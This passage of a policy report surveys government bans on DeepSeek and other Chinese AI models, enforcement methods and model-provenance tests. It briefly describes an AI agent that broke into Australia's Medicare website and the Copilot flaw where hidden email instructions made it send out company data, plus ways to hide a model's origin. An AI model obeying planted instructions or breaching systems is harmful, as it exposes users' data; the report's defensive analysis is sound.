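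A new order applies to an existing contract only after the agency adds it to the contract. The duties to check the database and report apply without a contract change, so a supplier may have to report a product that its contract does not yet forbid.

The weakest part of the clause is the inquiry, which requires a supplier to check only the information it already holds, without an audit. A firm that bought a chatbot component and never asked which model was inside could honestly report that it had found nothing. A supplier that hides what it knows takes a much greater risk, because the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from companies that defraud it.

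The clause covers off-the-shelf goods, largely as Inside Global Tech warned early on. According to DHS, an overhaul of the purchasing rules has since moved the FASCSA prohibition to FAR section 40.202(e) and streamlined the procedure. Newer contracts may therefore contain similar duties under a different number.

### The advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026, between the order and its publication, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a separate joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation since at least late 2024. The companies had taken "billions of tokens" from the models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Bot Mutiny. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

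American companies had made similar accusations earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic said it had traced about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of them, far fewer than Moonshot or MiniMax. The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to how much a developer gained, because a few well-chosen questions can improve a model a lot.

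DHS did not base its order on distillation, and the advisory came out more than six weeks after the order. The order protects information that agencies hold, whereas distillation harms the American companies whose models DeepSeek copies. Removing DeepSeek from civil servants' computers denies the company some customers but does not stop it from sending more questions to American chatbots.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

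FASCSA can also affect American suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing his department to label the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

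Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) noted that the government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and warned that punishing a leading American company could help cheaper Chinese rivals. The headline was a little unfair, because the December 2025 law had already required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models, but no official had given DeepSeek the same label.

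The Pentagon acted against Anthropic under a different part of FASCSA from the one used for exclusion and removal orders. The part it used lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the council. The agency head must explain the decision in writing and consider milder measures. The supplier normally gets 30 days to respond, but the agency can act first if it decides the matter is urgent.

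Anthropic sued in two courts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. The judge temporarily blocked the president's instruction and a second supply chain label that the Pentagon had issued under an older defence law. Anthropic challenged the FASCSA label in the D.C. Circuit, which backed the Pentagon. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the court read the Act broadly, and contractors might now be more careful about airing their disputes with the department.

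FASCSA's wording helps explain the result. The older defence law defines a supply chain risk as something an "adversary" might do to a product, such as sabotaging it or using it to spy. FASCSA instead refers to "any person", so the government does not have to show a link to a foreign country.

There is a reasonable argument for applying the Act to a company like Anthropic, because a developer that can change or withdraw a model has some power over whoever depends on it. A military commander may not care whether that developer is in California or Hangzhou. But Congress wrote the definition with sabotage and hidden functions in mind. Anthropic stated its limits openly during a contract negotiation, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

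The ruling would make it harder for DeepSeek to challenge the order. Any case would go to the same court, and DeepSeek has no comparable public dispute with the government to support a claim of retaliation. It could still argue that DHS's evidence did not justify banning its models, as opposed to its app.

### The clause on American AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, proposed a much broader rule in March 2026. Its draft clause would have required contractors to use only American AI systems in their government work. That would have excluded France's Mistral and South Korea's Upstage as well as DeepSeek, without any review by the council. The draft would also have required AI suppliers to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose, a condition Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over.

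GSA revised the clause after public comments and issued it at the start of October as a deviation, a departure from the standard purchasing rules that officials can use immediately. It had not yet completed the formal rulemaking, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Because the rulemaking is still to come, GSA could change the clause's terms on foreign models before it becomes a permanent regulation.

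## Which criteria decide what is restricted?

Most of the rules on foreign AI tools restrict either a company by name or products from a particular country. Fewer depend on what a tool does with data, and no DeepSeek ban depends on a test of the model itself. Governments use five tests in all:

- the developer's name, as in Australia, New York, Virginia and the US federal order
- the developer's country, as in Taiwan and, in part, Kansas
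- where the data goes and how the company handles it, as in Italy's privacy order
- how sensitive the data or the task is, as in South Korea's data classes
- a technical evaluation, as in Taiwan's reviews of products that are not Chinese

A restriction can depend on which country controls the developer (an origin criterion) or on a tool's data handling, security or behaviour (a risk criterion). A ban on a named company can rest on either. Davies reported in *DeepSeek* that Taiwan's digital ministry justified its ban by calling DeepSeek "a Chinese product". Australian minister Tony Burke said his government's ban was about the risk to government and had nothing to do with where the app is based.

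In principle, a company is better off being restricted for a security flaw than for its nationality, because it can fix the flaw. But Australia restricted DeepSeek because a foreign government could order it to hand over data, and DeepSeek could only remove that risk by leaving China.

### The developer's name

A list of names is the easiest test to apply, because a clerk can see that the DeepSeek app is off limits without knowing anything about Chinese law or encryption. The usual error is to omit equivalent products such as Moonshot's Kimi, which most of the bans don't cover. A list can also cover too much, because a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model on an offline computer has the same name as the app.

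On 9 July 2025 the Czech government gave ministries and other state bodies 30 days to stop using DeepSeek's products on state-owned devices, according to NÚKIB (2025), the national cyber security agency. The ban covers the interface that lets other companies build DeepSeek into their apps. It explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open models if they run locally, cannot contact the company's servers and have fully public source code. The last condition is as awkward as the similar one in Australia.

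NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) sets a different kind of rule for operators of essential systems, such as energy companies and hospitals. They must rate the threat from DeepSeek's products as "High", meaning likely to very likely, on any device that connects to those systems. They then work out how much harm the threat could do and choose security measures to match. An electricity company would have to apply the rating to engineers' laptops that connect to the regulated systems, but not to a press office laptop that doesn't.

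This is stricter than Australia's "strong encouragement" to infrastructure companies, but it isn't a ban. The warning also protects public buyers from complaints by suppliers. Czech law forbids public buyers to create unjustified obstacles to competition, and NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025) explains that a buyer who follows the warning does not create one. Companies and individuals outside the cyber security law have no duties under the warning.

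The exemption for local copies fits NÚKIB's formal reasons, which are the app's poor security, the data it collects and Chinese law. The agency's warning also describes censorship in DeepSeek's answers, which would affect local copies too, but only as background.

The weak point of the Czech design is that operators analyse their own risks. In its report on 2025, NÚKIB listed unsystematic risk analysis and serious shortcomings in supplier management among the main faults it had found in 22 inspections and audits. An operator that analyses its risks badly could rate the threat correctly and still do little about it.

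On 1 November 2025, a new Czech cyber security law replaced the one under which NÚKIB had issued its DeepSeek warning. By February 2026 the agency had issued more than 4,800 decisions designating regulated providers and expected the total to pass 6,000, according to the law firm Kinstellar's alert *The Czech Cybersecurity Authority Calls Upon Entities to Notify Their Regulated Services* (2026). It isn't clear whether the warning automatically binds all the newly regulated providers. NÚKIB still issues public notices about Chinese software. It was preparing one on a Chinese rival to Microsoft Office, according to Sedlák's *Český stát varuje před čínskou konkurencí Office a Google Docs*.

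### The developer's country

A restriction based on country covers the next popular chatbot from that country without a new decision. It also fits the legal argument about China better than a restriction on a named company, because the laws that worry officials apply to every Chinese company.

NÚKIB's warning cites China's rules on reporting security flaws, which are unrelated to chat data. Since 2021, Chinese technology makers have had to report any flaw they discover to the industry ministry within two days, and they are barred from telling foreign organisations. The ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security, so Chinese spies could learn of a flaw in a product before its foreign customers do. The authorities take the duty to report seriously. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company, which had found a severe flaw in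 Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it before telling the ministry.

The Netherlands bars civil servants from using the DeepSeek app under a policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), a list compiled by Reuters. The government first applied this policy to TikTok in 2023. It concerns only programmes aimed at the Netherlands, chiefly those of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Otherwise it would also cover American apps, since the United States has an offensive cyber programme too.

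The Dutch policy restricts apps based on hacking by their home state, regardless of how secure the apps themselves are. It would therefore ban a well-built Chinese app but allow a badly built Canadian one. Reuters still listed the ban in January 2026.

The European Commission proposed a country test for the whole EU on 20 January 2026, in a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The Commission could designate countries that pose serious security concerns and then identify high-risk suppliers from those countries. Organisations in 18 critical sectors, including energy, health and banking, might have to keep those suppliers out of the most important parts of their systems. Mobile network operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within three years.

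The proposal would restrict an AI tool only if the Commission decided that the tool was an important part of such a system, and it doesn't mention China or DeepSeek. It would probably apply to an AI agent that helps run an electricity grid long before it applied to a chatbot in the grid company's press office. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law, which usually takes more than a year for laws of this size. For now, the EU has a toolbox of supply chain measures that national authorities published on 13 February 2026, but it does not bind companies.

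China also applies a country test, but through an approval system. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The internet regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. A 2024 technical standard requires a public chatbot built on another company's foundation model to use a registered one, so a Chinese firm could not simply fine-tune an American open-weight model and offer it to the public. Apple, which offers ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, turned to Alibaba for AI on the phones it sells in China.

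China's interim measures do not apply to companies and laboratories that use a model internally. Its tiers are therefore the reverse of most others. Taiwan restricts chatbot use by officials but not by citizens, whereas China's strictest AI rules are meant to protect the public from unapproved answers. There seem to be no reports that China has replaced the interim measures. American companies also keep their services out of China, so lifting the Chinese restrictions would not by itself make ChatGPT available there.

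Russia's main restriction applies to foreign software in general. A presidential decree of March 2022 banned state bodies from using it on their most important infrastructure systems from 1 January 2025. A law in force since September 2025 also requires private operators such as banks to switch to Russian software, by deadlines the government is to set. These rules apply equally to Chinese and American software, although Russia treats the two countries differently as partners. In February 2025 President Putin told Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to work with Chinese researchers on AI, Insurance Journal reported.

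A country test will ban some safe tools, such as a translation model from a Chinese university that runs on an offline computer. It will also miss dangerous tools from friendly countries. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website would have passed every country test described here except China's and Russia's.

Country tests would also become more expensive to follow if the prices of permitted tools rose. In its report on 2025, NÚKIB thought it likely that Western AI services would become less reliable or much more expensive for Czech companies within two years, which could push them towards Chinese models. Its forecast depended on investors losing patience with OpenAI and its rivals. That has become more plausible since AI shares fell in late 2026, but the companies' revenues have also grown very quickly.

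### Where the data goes

Data rules apply to what a company does with information, whatever country the company comes from. They fit well with the best-supported complaint about DeepSeek, that it stores foreigners' chats in China. A company can also see from them what it would have to change.

Italy's privacy order is a rule of this kind, though it covers only two companies. A second Czech warning, from September 2025, is broader and names no company. NÚKIB (2025) warned operators about sending data to China, Hong Kong or Macau, or to organisations based there, and about equipment that can be managed remotely from those places. Its examples include security cameras, solar inverters, electric cars and large language models. As with the DeepSeek warning, operators must rate the threat "High" and respond to it, but the warning doesn't directly ban anything.

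Because the Czech warning includes organisations based in China, it would cover a service with servers in Frankfurt that sent data to a company in Hangzhou. Italy's scoring rule for cloud services is based only on the location of the data centre, so it would not take that transfer into account. The Czech warning would also cover an American company that sent its customers' data to a contractor in Shanghai, which a ban on Chinese brands would not.

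Finding out where an app sends data is hard. A partner of NÚKIB found that DeepSeek's phone app also sent data to servers in Russia managed by a company in the Alibaba group. An administrator watching only for connections to China would have missed this traffic.

Data rules don't cover dangers that don't depend on sending data abroad, such as a local copy of R1 that slants a briefing on Taiwan or follows hidden instructions in an email. They can also be too strict. A weather station that sends temperature readings to a server in Shenzhen would fall under them, even though the readings reveal little. The Czech approach handles such cases better than a ban would, because an operator can consider how little harm the data could do.

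### How sensitive the data or task is

South Korea's data classes and Australia's limits on public chatbots depend mainly on the information an official enters. India's finance ministry took a simpler approach at the start of February 2025, asking employees not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, for official purposes, because they could put confidential documents at risk. The advice doesn't distinguish between American and Chinese companies, or between secret and public files.

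Banning AI tools regardless of who owns them protects a budget draft from OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek. This makes sense for a government that has no particular reason to trust either the United States or China with its tax plans, and it avoids arguments about who owns a company. But it also bans many safe uses, such as checking the grammar of a press release. The ban becomes harder to follow as companies build AI into search engines, email and word processors, because a civil servant may now use AI at work without choosing to.

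The finance ministry's advice was not a policy for the whole Indian government. In the same week, the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which would keep the data in the country. In January 2026, Reuters still reported the ministry's advice as India's position.

A rule based on sensitivity can also be more fine-grained than India's, as the Korean scheme is. But it depends only on the sensitivity of the information entered into a tool, so it doesn't address the risk that an agent reading only public web pages could pick up hostile instructions from one of them.

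### A technical evaluation

Only an evaluation examines the tool itself, so a safe Chinese model could pass where an unsafe American one failed. Based on CAISI's hijacking tests, a ministry might have rejected DeepSeek's R1-0528 in 2025 but allowed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for simple work in 2026. Texas bans GLM-5.2 on state devices regardless of test results because Z.ai is on its list.

The best example of a tool meeting a risk criterion is an American one, Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. In March 2024 the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives told offices that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use" because the House's cyber security office thought it could leak data to cloud services the House had not approved. Technicians removed Copilot from House computers and blocked it. The decision concerned the commercial version, and Microsoft was already planning a version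 for government customers.

In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would give its staff a version of Copilot with stronger legal and data protections, starting with up to 6,000 licences. The House had objected to a specific flow of data, and Microsoft was able to change it. It may also have helped that House leaders wanted Congress to use more AI and that Microsoft had just offered many federal agencies a free year of Copilot. The House does not appear to have published any test results, so outsiders can't judge how demanding its review was.

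Copilot passed a test about where data is stored, but that test doesn't cover every risk. In June 2025, three months before the announcement, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker steal information from a company's files by emailing one of its employees. Hidden instructions in the email made Copilot send the data out, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

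DeepSeek's app could not meet the House's condition while the company keeps its servers in China. The R1 model could meet it if run on a House-approved American cloud service, because the data would never leave that service. A risk criterion like the one for Copilot would therefore distinguish the app from the downloaded model, which most bans on DeepSeek do not clearly do.

Evaluations take time and go out of date. A developer can change a hosted model overnight, and a small agency has nobody who can test the new version. Evaluations are also weakest at detecting behaviour that was deliberately planted in a model. A government that considers planted behaviour a serious risk has a reason to keep an origin criterion even for models that test well.

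### Four cases

The table applies each set of rules to the same four cases to show how the tests differ. In the first, a civil servant opens the DeepSeek app on a work phone. In the second, an agency downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own servers. In the third, a local contractor sells the agency a help-desk chatbot fine-tuned from those weights. In the fourth, the agency buys a similar chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both chatbots run on the agency's own computers. "No answer" means the text of the rules does not settle the case.

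| Jurisdiction | DeepSeek app on a work phone | DeepSeek weights on own servers | Product fine-tuned from DeepSeek | Product built on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Banned | No answer | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Italy | No direct ban, but hard to justify for personal data | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| South Korea | Blocked at many ministries | No ban, but needs a security review | No ban, but needs a security review | No ban, but needs a security review |
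| Australia (federal) | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | No ban, but the agency must check for foreign control |
| Czech Republic | Banned | Probably allowed if it can't contact DeepSeek | Probably allowed if it can't contact DeepSeek | No ban |
| Texas | Banned | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| New York | Banned | No answer | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Virginia | Banned | No answer | Probably allowed | Allowed |
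| Kansas | Banned | Probably banned | No answer | No answer |
| US federal civilian agencies | Banned | Very probably banned | Very probably banned | Allowed by the DeepSeek order |

The rules are largely consistent on the app but differ on the downloaded weights. Australia and the Czech Republic probably allow the weights, because their restrictions are based on concerns about data and a local copy doesn't send data abroad. Kansas and the US federal government restrict the model itself. New York's and Virginia's rules cover apps, and nobody has had to decide whether weights count as an app.

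Moving the fine-tuned chatbot to the contractor's rented servers would change how several of the rules apply. The Australian exemption would no longer apply, Taiwan's stricter cloud rules probably would, and the Czech text, which requires a model "deployed locally", could be read either way. If the chatbot instead sent its questions to DeepSeek's paid interface, Australia, the Czech Republic and the US federal government would all ban it. NÚKIB included that interface because a customer may not be able to tell that a third-party app is using it.

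The same firm could still sell its DeepSeek chatbot to a private museum, because the US orders bind organisations outside the federal government only in their work as contractors or subcontractors, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

The US federal order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't restrict Qwen but probably bans an offline copy of DeepSeek's R1. Neither an origin criterion nor a data criterion explains this difference, because both developers are Chinese and neither model would send data to China when run offline. An evaluation could justify the difference if Qwen proved much harder to hijack, but the order doesn't rely on one.

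Georgia's failed bill came closest to settling the Qwen case because it covered every Chinese developer. But an agency's lawyers would still have had to decide whether the chatbot's developer was Alibaba, which trained the model, or the Georgia firm that fine-tuned it.

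## How are the rules enforced, and can a banned model be found inside a product?

Governments enforce these rules mostly with the controls that large offices already use to manage their computers. Those controls can keep the DeepSeek app off an official phone, but they rarely show which model runs inside another company's product. Researchers have developed tests of a model's provenance, meaning which earlier models it was built from. The tests can often identify a close relative of a known model, especially when the tester has the weights, but they are sometimes wrong and are poor at detecting distillation.

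### Blocking the app

Most agencies manage their phones and laptops centrally. An administrator can see which apps are on each device, stop staff from installing others and delete a banned app remotely. This works well for the DeepSeek app on official equipment, but it doesn't cover employees' own phones, and deleting the app does not block DeepSeek's website.

A network filter can block DeepSeek's website for every device on the office network by refusing connections to listed addresses. A phone can get round it by switching to mobile data. Because the filter recognises only addresses, it would miss a clerk using a copy of R1 on an American company's website. It would also miss a product whose maker forwarded questions to DeepSeek from its own servers, because the office would see only a connection to the maker.

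Some offices go further and allow only software on an approved list, so a new chatbot is off limits without anyone having to ban it by name. But an office usually approves a product once, while the supplier may change the model inside it many times. An office that had approved the American coding tool Cursor could have received a model built on a Chinese one in a later update.

Administrators can also search computers for downloaded weights. Every file has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a scanner can compare the hashes of the files on a computer with those of the files DeepSeek has published. This finds only exact copies, because fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on a smaller computer changes the file and therefore its hash.

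### What suppliers declare

Once a model is inside a supplier's product, the government depends mainly on what the supplier knows and is willing to disclose. In the United States, contractors only have to search the information they already have. Some of the rules are also unclear. The purchasing rules forbid a banned product "used in performance of a contract" but do not define the phrase, according to National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025). For example, it is unclear whether a translation agency breaks the rule if its only use of DeepSeek is by an accountant chasing late invoices.

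An auditor who checked a company's payments for signs of a banned model would probably find nothing. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use Chinese models, but they told congressional investigators that they had not paid any of the developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their accounts might show only the cost of renting servers.

A technical audit could find more, because an auditor with access to the servers could look at the weights, the settings and the records of training runs, such as those Upstage showed its critics in South Korea. But the supplier has to keep such records, and the buyer needs a contract that lets it see them.

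In a reply to Congress, DoorDash reconstructed some of its own use of Chinese models. It counted 25 model families that it had approved and used more than trivially, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. The count left out smaller uses, even though an engineer could paste a secret document into a model that costs almost nothing to run.

### How well do agencies comply?

There is very little public evidence of how the rules are enforced. Virginia gave its agencies a week to report that they had complied with its ban, and Australian federal agencies had to report to Home Affairs. Neither government seems to have published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how many copies of the app were found or whether anyone checked the reports.

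In November 2017, two months after the order against Kaspersky, a US homeland security official told Congress that about 15 per cent of the agencies that had reported back had found traces of its software. There seems to be no comparable figure for DeepSeek.

There also seems to be no published survey of how many civil servants use DeepSeek despite a ban. Surveys of workers in general suggest that some do. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That figure covers every AI tool and every kind of employer, and a ban on one chatbot is probably easier to obey because staff can often use another.

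No government appears to have announced a penalty for using DeepSeek in breach of a device or purchasing ban. The lack of announced penalties is weak evidence of how many people break the rules, because most of the bans carry no fine and employers normally keep disciplinary cases private. The best published check on compliance was of DeepSeek itself. Italian officials found its website still answering questions ten months after the privacy order.

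### How a foreign model gets into a product

Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of AI workloads worldwide in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). They also made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which describes the House committees' report of 20 November. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one engineer may download ten models and use none.

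Fine-tuning is the most straightforward way to build a model into a product. Airbnb runs its own fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US-based provider's servers. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A guest asking about a refund would not know that Qwen was involved.

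Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a model's political slant. In Uganda, a local-language chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

A developer can also merge models, typically by averaging their corresponding weights in chosen proportions. In 2025 the German company TNG merged DeepSeek's R1 with a version of V3 and released the result as R1T Chimera. TNG named both source models, but someone else could merge Chimera with a third model and not mention DeepSeek.

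Renaming can hide a model even from professional users. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, sold a coding model called Composer 2 that it had built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not allege that Anysphere, Airbnb or DoorDash had broken any law. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

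Cloud companies resell access to models they did not make. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud services within two weeks of its release in January 2025. A software firm that uses R1 through them has a contract with Microsoft or Amazon, and DeepSeek's name may appear only in a settings file.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, leaves the least trace of a banned model in a product. The American chipmaker Nvidia chose to disclose in 2025 that it had trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The models' weights came from Meta's Llama, so a product that uses them contains none of DeepSeek's weights. A less open company could have kept the training source secret.

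A product may pass through several of these steps before a buyer sees it. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, warned that Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in chatbots without knowing that the underlying model was Chinese.

After a banned model is found, replacing it can take months. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. A federal supplier in that position could obey an order to remove the product at once only by switching it off.

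### Comparing weights

When a developer fine-tunes a model, most of its weights change very little. A tester who has the weights of both models can therefore compare them directly. The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

The score is 1 if the lists are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B, a French open-weight model, with the original and got 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Their tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of each model at fixed positions instead of downloading it all, so a scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection.

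Long periods of further training can weaken this measure. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes a more durable one. The tester calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which help determine which earlier words a model draws on. This gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The tester then normalises the curves of two models and calculates the correlation between them.

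In July 2025 an anonymous group used this method to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The correlation between the two models was 0.927. Unrelated pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.7, but people argued over the number for days before they saw that comparison. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's online analysis soon disappeared, so no neutral party could rerun it.

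Bin Adil and Aamir's tool combines these two measures with two others into a probability, and reports a match only at 0.90 or higher. On 13 models whose developers had documented the parents, it identified the right parent every time, and it raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The results are good, but the test was small. A tool that wrongly matched one in every hundred unrelated pairs would still get through 107 of them without an error about a third of the time.

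The same tool can estimate the recipe of a merged model. It looks for shares *α* that add up to 1 and best satisfy

*y* ≈ *α*₁*x*₁ + *α*₂*x*₂ + …

where *y* is a sample of the merged model's weights and each *x* is the matching sample from a possible parent. The creator of one merged model, Monarch-7B, had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool came within 0.011 of each. The tester has to supply the list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing, the shares are misleading.

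Developers can deliberately defeat some of these comparisons. Reordering the units inside a layer leaves a model's answers unchanged but moves its weights to different positions, so a direct comparison finds no match. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and are unaffected by reordering. The resulting fingerprints clearly separated related models from unrelated ones and stayed stable after instruction tuning and compression.

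Adding layers to a model can also hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *FNF* (2026) calls this "weight repackaging" and proposes comparing the models' internal activity on the same inputs. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also runs the models, but compares how their attention shifts between pairs of slightly different prompts. With 60 such probes, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. Methods designed for text models do much worse on models that also handle images, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

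Comparing weights cannot detect distillation into a separately trained model, because the two models share no weights. Access is the other large obstacle, since Airbnb's versions of Qwen are not on a public website and a ministry would need its supplier's permission to examine a similar model.

### Comparing answers

A tester who cannot get a product's model weights can still send it prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the product and its suspected parent model the same unfinished sentences and compares the next token each one produces. The measure *μ* is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

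Unrelated models also agree quite often, so the tester needs a baseline. The product therefore answers the same prompts as several control models that are definitely not its parents. It counts as derived from the suspect only if it agrees with the suspect significantly more often than with every control. For each control *i*, the tester calculates a *z* score, which in its usual form is

*z* = (*μ* − *μᵢ*) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*)

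where *T* is the number of prompts and *p* is the average of the two shares.

In an invented example, a library's chatbot agrees with R1 on 520 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 430. Then *z* is about 4, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 100,000. With ten controls the tester makes ten comparisons, so the method tightens the thresholds to keep the total risk of a chance finding at 5 per cent. The gap here would meet even the strictest threshold.

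Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts for each. Between 90 and 95 per cent of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. With more prompts, they found more of the derived models but also reported more false matches, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models.

The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the matches on the more varied of the two benchmarks were correct. If all the controls are general-purpose models, two medical chatbots that different companies trained on similar textbooks may look as if one was derived from the other.

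Heavy retraining can hide which model another was built from, and the study did not test models whose developers had deliberately disguised their answers. The models it tested had at most 4 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. A finished product is also harder to test than the model alone. A library chatbot might respond to an unfinished sentence by offering to renew a book, so the tester would probably need access to the model behind it.

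A product may be derived from more than one parent model. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure how far each candidate model's answers are from the product's. They then shuffle these distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would make one look as close as the closest candidate does. If that is rare, they move the closest candidate to a list of likely parents and repeat the test on the rest.

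In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method's list included both in 96 per cent of cases and contained 2.1 models on average. The method can guarantee finding all the true parents at a chosen rate, but only with enough prompts and only if the parents are among the candidates. Qiu and colleagues see such tools as a first screening before experts check more closely.

Distillation is also hard to detect, because a model may imitate another model's answers without being distilled from it if its training data included many web pages that the other model wrote. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) reports that tests of whether a developer trained a model on particular data often have high error rates, and proposes comparing the style and meaning of a model's typical outputs instead.

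### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can make its model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint in it. In the simplest design, the developer trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then asks a suspect product those questions and counts the odd answers. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each odd answer, the probability of it giving five or more out of ten would be below one in a trillion.

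*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) uses a subtler mark called PROSE. The developer trains the model to organise its answers on one subject according to private templates, so the signature is spread over many normal-looking answers. A statistical test checks whether a product's answers follow the templates, which requires only asking the product questions. The test confirmed ownership in all 57 combinations of model and condition, with no false alarms among the unmarked models tested.

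This helps the developer much more than it helps a government, because only the developer can plant the mark before release and knows the secret. DeepSeek lets anyone modify and resell R1, so it has little reason to trace copies. Other Chinese developers may have more reason, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But those developers would be looking for unpaid fees and would have no duty to help an American agency enforce a ban. Determined users may also be able to remove the mark. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research from 2025 in which attackers defeated fingerprints that their designers had believed robust.

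### How many alarms would be false?

Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when few products contain a banned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government buys 1,000 AI products, and 50 of them contain a model that its rules cover. Its test catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

On average, the test would flag 47.5 of the 50 covered products and 47.5 of the 950 others, so half of the roughly 95 flagged products would be false positives. The table shows how these numbers change with the assumptions, still for 1,000 products and a test that catches 95 per cent of covered ones.

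| Invented scenario | Covered products flagged | Innocent products flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 covered, 5% false alarms | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 50 covered, 1% false alarms | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 300 covered, 5% false alarms | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 50 covered, 5% false alarms, flagged products take a second, independent test | 45.1 | 2.4 | 95% |

The third scenario resembles a ban on all Chinese models, which would cover many more products than a ban on DeepSeek. A flag would be right more often simply because there would be more covered products to find. For the same reason, the results of Nikolić and colleagues would probably not carry over to government purchasing, since 383 of the 531 models in their larger benchmark were derived from others.

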